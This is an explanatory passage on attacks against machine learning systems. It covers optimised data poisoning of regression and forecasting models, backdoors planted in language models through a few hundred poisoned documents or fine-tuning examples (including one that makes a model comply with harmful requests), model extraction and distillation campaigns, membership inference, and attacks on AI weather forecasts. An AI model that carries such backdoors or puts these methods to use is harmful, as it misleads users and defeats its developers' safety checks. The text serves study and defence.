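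The attack is harder to calculate than evasion, because its success depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. The attacker picks some records, the trainer fits a model to the mixture, and only then can anyone measure the damage. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as two problems, one inside the other. In slightly simpler notation:

choose P to maximise W(V, θ*)

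where θ* is the θ that minimises L(T ∪ P, θ)

The second line is the trainer's problem. T is the set of genuine training records, and P is the set of planted ones. The trainer looks for the parameters θ that minimize the loss L on the combined set T ∪ P, and θ* is the result. The first line is the attacker's problem. V is a separate set of records with no poison in it, and W measures how badly the trained model does on V. The attacker wants W to be as high as possible.

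To find damaging false records, the attacker adds some to the training data, trains a model on the mixture and measures the damage. The attacker then works out how a small change to each false record would alter the trained parameters and therefore the damage, changes the records to increase it, and trains again. An attacker who can't see the training data can collect similar data and practise on that.

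The choice of V and W determines the kind of attack. If V contains records of every sort, the attacker is trying to make the model worse in general, which is called an availability attack. A fraudster who wants one broker's applications approved would include only those applications in V, and would want the other predictions to stay accurate so that the lender has no reason to investigate. In a backdoor attack, V contains inputs that carry the trigger, and the attacker wants the model to behave normally on all other inputs.

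### One record against a hundred

A small regression shows how much a single record can do. Suppose a model predicts y from x with a straight line through the origin, ŷ = s × x. The slope that minimises the squared error is

s = Σxy / Σx²

Suppose 100 honest records have Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 100, so the slope is 1. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds one record.

| Added record (x, y) | Σx² | Σxy | Slope |
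|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| (10, −10) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | 109 | 91 | 0.83 |
| (1, −1) | 101 | 99 | 0.98 |
| (1, −100) | 101 | 0 | 0 |

The record (10, −10) makes up less than 1% of the data, yet it wipes out the relationship that the other hundred records agree on. Its power comes from its distance from the rest. Statisticians call this leverage, and in this model a record's leverage is its share of Σx²:

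h = x² / Σx² (with the new record included in the sum)

new slope = (1 − h) × old slope + h × (y / x)

The new slope is a weighted average of the slope fitted to the honest records alone and the slope of a line from the origin to the bad record. At x = 10, the bad record's leverage is 100/200, so it counts for as much as all the honest records together. If the trainer rejects any value outside the range −3 to 3, the worst remaining record of this kind, (3, −3), has a leverage of only 9/109, or about 8%.

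The limit has to cover y as well as x. The record (1, −100) has a leverage of about 1% and still brings the slope to zero, because its y value is so extreme. Even with limits on both, an attacker can make up for weaker records by planting more. Twelve copies of (3, −3) push the slope slightly below zero, but they amount to 11% of the data. More honest data also help. Added to 10,000 honest records of the same kind, one record at (10, −10) lowers the slope only to 0.98.

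Backdoors can escape this dilution. Suppose the model has a second input, z, which is 1 when an odd marker appears in the record and 0 otherwise, so that ŷ = s × x + v × z. No honest record contains the marker. The attacker plants one record with x = 1, z = 1 and y = 11. The best fit is now s = 1 and v = 10. The honest records determine s but don't affect v, since z is zero in all of them, and v = 10 fits the planted record exactly. The result would be the same with a million honest records. Accuracy on a test set without the marker would not change, as in the rare-corner problem, except that here the attacker created the corner deliberately.

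The attack is harder in real training. Many trainers penalise large weights, which would shrink v. A neural network also learns in small steps and usually needs to process an example many times to learn from it.

### Wrong doses of warfarin

Most early work on poisoning concerned classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues were the first to study poisoning in linear regression systematically, using three public datasets. The models predicted the weekly dose of warfarin (a drug that slows blood clotting) for a patient, the interest rate on loans made through the platform Lending Club, and the sale prices of houses. The experiments used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, and false records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. The attacker had to keep every value within the range of the genuine data.

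The attacks still worked, raising the mean squared error to as much as 155.7 times its original value. An older attack, adapted from one on classifiers, did much less damage, partly because it kept each false record's y fixed and adjusted only the inputs. On the house data, with a common type of penalised regression called LASSO and a 20% poisoning rate, the older attack raised the mean squared error to 0.054 and the best new one raised it to 0.369. Prices were scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of about 61% of the gap between the cheapest house and the most expensive. On the loan data, the highest mean squared error for the same type of model was 0.0376, which corresponds to a typical error of about 19% of the range of interest rates. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the loan data was less affected because a straight line fitted it poorly even before the attack,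 so the false records could not be placed as far from the genuine ones.

With LASSO and 20% poison, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, by at least 139% for half and by at least 359% for a tenth. (The paper's text describes these figures as averages, but its table gives quantiles.) A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so changes larger than that must nearly all be overdoses. For a patient who should get 30 milligrams a week, an increase of 139% means about 72 milligrams. At 8% poison, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

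A pharmacist would probably catch many of these errors, and a hospital that tested the model on trusted records would catch the attack, because such a large overall loss of accuracy is hard to hide. An attacker could more easily hide targeted attacks, which Jagielski and colleagues left for later work.

Their fastest attack is more worrying than one would think from the averages. It uses only some statistical properties of the data and minimal access to the model, takes a fraction of a second where the full optimisation takes minutes, and in one case did 11% more damage than the best optimised attack. In most tests, attacks they designed on substitute data also did about as much damage as those designed on the real training data. Keeping the training set secret therefore gives a lender or a hospital little protection. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) extended this work in *Data Poisoning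 Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* with another black-box attack, which they tried on a medical case. Both groups also proposed defences, including trimmed regression, which drops the records that fit worst.

### A trigger in the traffic

Forecasting models can carry backdoors too. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked models that forecast many related series at once, such as traffic counts from a network of road sensors. Some cities already use such forecasts to time their traffic lights. The attacker adds a trigger to the historical data, a small fluctuation four time steps long, and overwrites the next seven steps with the pattern they want the model to forecast. A model trained on this data learns that the pattern follows the trigger.

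The attacker first trains a clean model to find the moments it forecasts worst, because poisoning worked best there in experiments. A second network then generates a trigger for each of those moments, using the recent readings and the correlations between sensors. Lin and colleagues solve the two-level problem approximately by alternately updating a stand-in forecasting model and the triggers. A cap limits the size of each trigger, and a penalty makes it fluctuate like ordinary noise.

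The attack poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. The models forecast 12 steps from the previous 12. The figures below are mean absolute errors averaged over three forecasting models. The middle columns show the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Data | Distance to target: clean model | Random triggers | BackTime | Error on clean inputs: clean model | BackTime |
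|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 | 17.27 | 18.23 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 24.34 | 22.60 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 | 19.30 | 19.67 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 | 12.75 | 8.43 |
| Electricity transformers (ETTm1) | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

On the first traffic dataset, the poisoned models came about as close to the attacker's target (17.52) as they normally come to the true values (18.23), which gave the attacker good control over the forecast. Accuracy on clean inputs barely fell, so an operator monitoring it would have had no warning. On the weather data, accuracy on clean inputs even improved by a third. Poisoning would not be expected to cause this, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

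The elaborate design of the triggers matters less than the headline result suggests. Randomly generated triggers achieved most of the effect on four of the five datasets. But this depends on the model. With TimesNet on the first traffic dataset, random triggers had no effect, while BackTime cut the distance from 28.63 to 20.83. Lin and colleagues also overstate the reduction for PEMS08, reporting 52.64% when their own averages give 47%.

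Two anomaly detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the poisoned data, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Both were general-purpose detectors, not built to look for this attack.

To use the backdoor, the attacker must also produce the trigger in the live data, in all the chosen sensors at the right moment. The power trader from the earlier examples would need to corrupt the archive of demand readings before the model is trained, then falsify readings from a batch of meters months later. Four small false readings per meter would then produce a forecast of the shape the trader chose. An attacker with lasting access to the meters but no access to the archive would do better with evasion. *BadTime* (2025) extends the method from 12-step forecasts to 720-step forecasts, which cover a month of hourly readings.

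### Medical falsehoods in a web corpus

Language models train on far more text than anyone can check. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. The attack replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on clean text, but matched them on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models.

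According to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 malicious articles about vaccines, making up one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. That increase is modest, but the benchmark result is more troubling because a hospital choosing between two models would probably rely on such scores.

This attack uses no trigger, so true articles dilute the false ones, as the honest records dilute the bad one in the regression. But a model presumably learns about vaccines mostly from texts about vaccines. If those texts made up a ten-thousandth of the corpus, a million false tokens would be one in 100,000 of all tokens but a tenth of those about vaccines. An attacker who picks a narrow subject therefore faces much less honest text than the size of the corpus suggests.

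Alber and colleagues also tested a screening method that compares a model's output with a database of established biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, gives the method's precision as 81.3%, which means about a fifth of what it flagged was not harmful.

### The 250-document study

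In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the difficulty of poisoning a model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, at least for one simple backdoor. Measuring by percentage makes poisoning look harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text, and 0.001% of that text is more articles for an attacker to write and get into the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount.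 At the standard ratio, the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns from such documents should produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and repeated each combination three times.

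The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable each token is given the ones before it, so random words have very high perplexity. Text is already visibly damaged when its perplexity rises by 50.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The smallest model's share was 22 times as large, but the attack was, if anything, weaker there. In Anthropic's own account of the study, the final increase in perplexity was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the others. The backdoor also appeared after a model had processed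 roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whether the trainers used half or double the usual amount of clean text.

The reason is probably the same as in the small regression with the marker. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them barely changes what the model has learned to produce after it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

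They checked the finding in other settings. Using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they resumed training from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Packing many into each training batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on the poison. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

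The 250 figure is now widely repeated, but the experiment behind it was limited. The backdoor made a model produce nonsense. This could be a nuisance, for instance if someone put the trigger on a website to stop models from processing the page, but it doesn't steal data or slant a credit decision. Anthropic notes that in earlier work, backdoors that insert flawed code or bypass safety rules were harder to plant. The largest model tested was also small compared with the systems that companies now sell. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that the result "does not by itself prove" that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

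Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model gets after its main training. On Pythia, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They conclude that attacks "become easier" as models grow, reasoning that a larger training set gives an attacker more places to put the same number of documents. That seems plausible, but their experiments measured only the number of documents required.

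*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (autumn 2026) describes backdoors that make a model produce an attacker's payload in tasks with software tools, and follows them through three later rounds of training. In one test, the trigger was a rare string at a random position in the prompt. The attack on a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 1.1% of the time after the main training, 16.2% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 12.5% (with a wide interval, from 1.9% to 22.4%) after the last round, which used reinforcement learning. Smaller models were less affected, at 4.8% and 1.3%. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in less than 0.1% of samples.

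So later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and in this test it made one stronger. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, over 600 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model. A second kind of poison, made up of examples of the behaviour instead of statements about it, had no effect on the two smaller models after later training. Nobody seems to have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful action that remains in the finished product.

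Researchers also haven't settled how widely the constant number holds. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites recent work by Subramanyam and colleagues in which the effect depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Both findings could be right. In the small regression, adding honest records weakens the effect of a false record that contradicts them, but not of one with its own trigger.

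### Where the bad records come from

Anthropic argues that getting any particular document into a developer's training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

How hard it is to insert bad records depends on the source of the data. Anyone can publish a web page, and language model developers copy billions of them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open training set. That is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data. Even if an editor removes a false passage an hour later, it remains in any copy of the page that a developer made in the meantime.

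Some models learn from what their users submit. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of security software that updates itself from reports on VirusTotal, a public site for sharing suspicious files. Attackers can file reports there too. Firms that build chatbots train them on people's ratings of answers, and Rando and Tramèr have shown that false ratings can plant a backdoor. An attacker could also get a job as one of the outside contractors whom developers hire to write fine-tuning examples, though Souly and colleagues note that how feasible this is has been less well studied.

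Even a lender that takes no data from the web can have its model poisoned, because its customers' applications and repayments become training data. Suppose a fraud ring takes out fifty small loans with the same unusual combination of job title, loan purpose and postcode, and repays every one. The records are all accurate, but the next model learns from them that the combination is safe. The ring then uses this backdoor to apply for large loans. Creating it costs the ring the interest on the fifty small loans. This invented case shows why checking records for accuracy doesn't rule out poisoning.

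A university or company that downloads a public dataset relies on whoever assembled it and on everyone who contributed to it. One poisoned copy can affect every model trained on it, which gives attackers more reason to target popular datasets.

An attacker can also supply a corrupted model instead of corrupted data. Training a large model is expensive, so researchers tend to share trained parameters and adapt them to their own tasks, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains. It cites PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the language model GPT-J that its makers placed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights was enough to insert a chosen false biomedical fact. In tests on 1,025 such facts, the model repeated the falsehoods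 but maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

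## What can an outsider learn by questioning a model?

Some attackers want to copy the model or learn facts about the people whose records trained it, rather than change a prediction. They can often do either by submitting inputs and studying the outputs.

### Four queries to a credit score

Suppose a lender's website returns a score, and the score is a weighted sum of three entries on a form:

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments + w₃ × years at address

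Income is in thousands of dollars. An outsider who knows none of the four coefficients can submit four made-up applications:

| Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score returned | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | b = 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 502 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 460 | w₂ = −40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 505 | w₃ = 5 |

The outsider now has the whole model. Recovering a model of this kind with d features takes d + 1 queries. If the website rejects an income of zero, the outsider can use other applications, as long as they give four independent equations.

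Many lenders use logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. The attacker can reverse that step:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), so ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

An attacker can convert the probabilities a logistic model returns into log-odds, so that an 8% chance of default becomes −2.44, and then recover the model by solving linear equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to logistic models trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input tested. On Google's prediction service, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a lender that trained its model on ten million old loans is no better protected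 than one that used a thousand.

Rounding the probabilities gives only limited protection. A rounded 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, which leaves the weighted sum uncertain by only 0.02 either way. With a rounded 0.99, the sum could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, so an attacker gets more precise information from applications that score near 0.50. For logistic models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only the predicted class.

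If the lender returns only "approve" or "decline", the attacker can hold two entries fixed and vary the third until the decision changes. Each query halves the range in which the change must lie, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Every point found this way lies on the boundary between approval and refusal and supplies one equation. A fraudster needs only this boundary, not the probabilities, which the attacker can't recover because doubling every coefficient and the cut-off would leave all the decisions the same.

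Hiding the probabilities therefore mainly makes the attack more expensive:

| Model | Output | Average queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | Probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic, two classes | Decision only | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic, several classes | Probabilities | 260 | 100% |
| Logistic, several classes | Decision only | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
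| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Decision only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

An attacker can also copy a decision tree, although it doesn't give equations to solve. A tree sorts applications into groups, and each group often has its own confidence value. The attacker changes one entry in an application at a time, and a new confidence value shows that the application has moved to another group. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries over about ten minutes to copy a tree trained on German credit records and hosted by the prediction service BigML. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, so no customer lost anything.

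A copy lets an attacker prepare an evasion attack offline. Suppose the lender in the example approves anyone who scores at least 580. An applicant with an income of $50,000, one missed payment and three years at the same address scores 575, and can use the copy to calculate that claiming a fourth year would be enough for approval. The lender can't limit or log these calculations. It would see only the few strange applications used to make the copy, perhaps months earlier and under other names, and then one that looks ordinary. An approximate copy is less reliable, since changes designed on one model don't always work on another.

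### Copying a commercial language model

Solving for the parameters becomes impractical as models grow. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries, about five per parameter, to match a network with 2,225 parameters on 99.96% of test inputs. Commercial language models have many billions of parameters. A competitor can instead train its own model to imitate the target's answers. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described this practice, called distillation, as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when a rival distils their models without permission.

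In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a letter to a US House committee, and Google disclosed a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models.

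Several of these campaigns tried to obtain the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. A copier learns more per query from a full chain of reasoning than from an answer alone, much as it learns more from a probability than from a decision. Google's models normally return only a summary of their reasoning, which limits what a copier can learn, as rounding probabilities does. The attackers tried to make Gemini output the full text. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the steps behind a completed answer.

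The reported numbers have since risen sharply. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. They came from over 3,500 accounts, all using the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. Two days before that report, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and, according to MeriTalk, accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

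Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. The counts depend on each company's judgement about which traffic was distillation, and they don't show how much of a rival's ability came from copying. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum acknowledges that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that critics widely accuse the American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

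In October 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had reduced the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, gives a more specific figure for reasoning text, so copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers in bulk. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. A rival can avoid querying Claude by buying logs of other people's conversations with it, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying.

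### Was this person in the data?

Suppose a hospital trains a model on records of patients at its addiction clinic to predict who will need more than a month of sick leave, and lets local doctors query it online. An employer who gets access already knows an employee's age, occupation and past absences. If the employer can work out that this employee's record was in the training data, it learns that the employee attended the clinic, even if the model never outputs a diagnosis.

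Membership inference is possible because models usually fit their training records somewhat better than new ones. The attacker submits the employee's details and calculates the model's loss on the real outcome. Early attacks treated any record with a loss below a fixed threshold as a member. This works badly because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains, such attacks can't reliably tell an easy non-member from a hard member.

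Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this problem through a likelihood-ratio test called LiRA. The attacker gathers records from similar people and trains many models, half of them with the employee's record included and half without. Each group gives a spread of losses on that record, which the attacker summarises as a bell curve. The attacker then compares the height of the two curves at the loss of the hospital's model:

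likelihood ratio = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

The figures below are invented.

| | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, models trained with the record | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average loss, models trained without it | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation in both groups | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Loss of the hospital's model | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.1 |

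Employee B has the lower loss, so a fixed threshold would pick out B and miss A. But B's low loss is almost no evidence of membership, because models predict B's ordinary record well even without training on it. A's loss is stronger evidence, because A's record is unusual and the hospital's model fits it much better than a model not trained on it probably would. People with unusual records are generally the most exposed.

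A ratio of 20 still doesn't make it likely that A was a patient. If one person in 100 with A's background attended the clinic, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17%.

For the same reason, an attack's average accuracy is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents attended the clinic, and someone runs an attack on every resident. One attack identifies 60% of the patients and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would be 75% accurate on an even mix of patients and non-patients. In the city, it flags 600 patients and 9,900 other people, so only about 6% of the people it flags are patients. A more cautious attack identifies only 10% of the patients but wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else. It would be only 55% accurate on the even mix, but in the city it flags 100 patients and 99 other people, so about half of the people it flags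 are patients.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard, and LiRA was ten times as powerful. Researchers are still improving on LiRA. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports finding over 25% more members than strong existing attacks at low false-positive rates. It presents the method as an auditing tool, and a hospital could run such attacks on its own model before releasing it.

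### The dispute over language models

It is less clear whether membership inference works on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Developers train these models on huge collections and process most documents only once or a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. Membership is also hard to define for text, since a document outside the training set may share long passages with one inside it. Duan and colleagues attributed some earlier successes to flawed tests. If all the members date from before a certain year and all the non-members from after it, an attack can score well just by recognising the date.

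Most of these studies used weak attacks, because LiRA requires training many comparison models and each language model takes a lot of compute to train. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) used LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training the comparison models on over 20 billion tokens. This stronger attack succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

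So weak attacks explain part of the earlier failure, but even a strong attack is far from reliable. The result also leaves the question open for today's commercial models, which are much larger and for which outsiders can't easily train comparison models. An AUC is an average over all thresholds, so an attack with a low AUC may still confidently identify a few unusual documents. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand patient notes, repeating each several times, has little reason to be reassured by results on web-scale training.

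### Rebuilding a face from a name

In model inversion, the attacker starts from an output and searches for an input that would produce it. With a face recognition model, the attacker picks a person's name, starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the probability the model gives to that name. Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces this way.

An attacker who copies the model first needs far fewer queries to recover faces from it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model trained to recognise 40 people. Inverting the model directly would have taken about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40. They instead used 41,216 queries to build an approximate copy, then recovered all 40 faces from the copy with no visible loss of quality.

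Faces are an unusually favourable case for an attacker because each class contains one person. Inverting the class "will need long sick leave" would give a composite of many patients, which is much less harmful. The attacker can learn more by targeting one missing fact. Suppose a dosing model uses age, weight and a genetic variant, and the attacker knows a patient's age, weight and dose but not the variant. The attacker tries each possible variant in the model and keeps the one whose predicted dose is closest to the actual dose.

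This may work just as well on someone whose record the hospital never had, because the link between gene and dose is a medical fact. The patient still loses privacy, but leaving their record out of the training data wouldn't have prevented it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from the presence of a single person's record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

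Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This ε is a privacy budget, not the perturbation budget of an evasion attack. Including the patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the trained model would be almost as likely without the patient's record. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

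This gives a direct limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. In the city example, that is about three of the 1,000 patients, along with 99 people wrongly flagged. At ε = 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so it sets no limit, although real attacks usually identify far fewer members than the formula allows.

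A statistical office can achieve this for a published count by adding random noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is negligible in a count of 12,000 households, but a true count of 3 could easily be published as 1 or 5. Counts of small groups therefore lose the most accuracy relative to their size. The office has a practical reason to accept some loss, because people who fear exposure may refuse to answer the next survey or lie in it.

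For neural networks, the usual method limits how far any one record can move the parameters in each training step, then adds noise to the step. This can greatly reduce accuracy. De and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at ε = 8 without using extra data, whereas ordinary training exceeds 95%. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in 2025, has a much stricter ε of 2. Google found that it performed roughly as well as models trained without privacy protection about five years earlier. Its guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose details appear in many passages gets weaker protection.

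Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training procedure that discards its data and sets every coefficient to zero. The procedure is perfectly private because nobody's record affects the result, but an outsider can still recover the whole model in d + 1 queries.

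## Can someone fake or hide a storm in an AI weather forecast?

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental agency, regularly publishes its AI models, and much of its training data is public too. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) therefore treat model theft as largely irrelevant there in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper that the IT company Eviden wrote for ECMWF. They also consider poisoning impractical, because the training data consists of well-documented historical records in which alterations would be easy to detect. They are more concerned about evasion, because anyone who has the model can compute its gradients.

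Someone could use a false forecast to make money in energy, farming or commodity trading. A false forecast could also cause a city to evacuate for a storm that isn't coming, or lead to the deaths of people who would have left the path of a real storm if the forecast had shown it.

### From observations to a grid

AI weather models usually start from a complete description of the atmosphere on a regular grid. Weather stations, buoys, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites rarely measure exactly at the grid points, and large areas have few instruments. Data assimilation uses these scattered measurements to estimate every variable at every grid point. Combining such different sources is a field of study in itself, according to Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here*.

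The calculation combines the new measurements with the background, a short-term forecast from the previous state of the grid. Suppose the background puts the temperature at one grid point at 18°C, with a typical error of 1°C, and a nearby instrument measures 20°C, with a typical error of 2°C. The assimilated value is the x that minimises

(x − 18)² / 1² + (x − 20)² / 2²

The answer is 18.4°C, a fifth of the way from the background to the measurement. The measurement's weight is

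k = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the background error and σ_o that of the observation error. If a hundred equally good instruments measure near the same point, each has a weight of only about 1%. Real systems solve this problem for millions of values together, and they also use known relationships between neighbouring places and between variables such as wind and pressure.

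Quality-control rules discard measurements that clash with their neighbours, earlier readings or the best available estimate, so someone who controls one thermometer has little influence on the grid. Controlling a satellite would give an attacker more influence. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) notes that satellites supply nearly 90% of all assimilated data, and that one in polar orbit can scan the whole Earth about every 12 hours. Nearly a hundred satellites contribute data, including 49 from the United States, 14 from Europe and three from China, so every agency depends on data from governments it may not trust.

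### How GenCast makes a forecast

GenCast, Google's AI weather model, takes the two latest states of the grid, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours later. It is a diffusion model, trained to recover data from versions with random noise added. To make a forecast, it starts with pure noise in place of the next state and removes the noise in 40 steps, each guided by the two known states. It then treats the result as the latest state and repeats the procedure, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds.

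Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times to get a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble. The spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. When Imgrund and colleagues wrote their paper, GenCast outperformed the best conventional system for forecasts of this range, for both everyday and extreme weather.

The randomness makes an attack harder, because a change that works with one draw of the starting noise may fail with another. The gradient also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to trace it back through 160 denoising steps for a two-day forecast.

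### Inventing extreme weather

Imgrund and colleagues got around this by replacing the 40 steps in each round with two. They drew the noise level for one step at random from the upper half of the range and for the other from the lower half. They repeated the calculation 50 times, drawing new noise levels and adjusting the input a little each time. Without the two-step approximation, the attack achieved only 59% of its full effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

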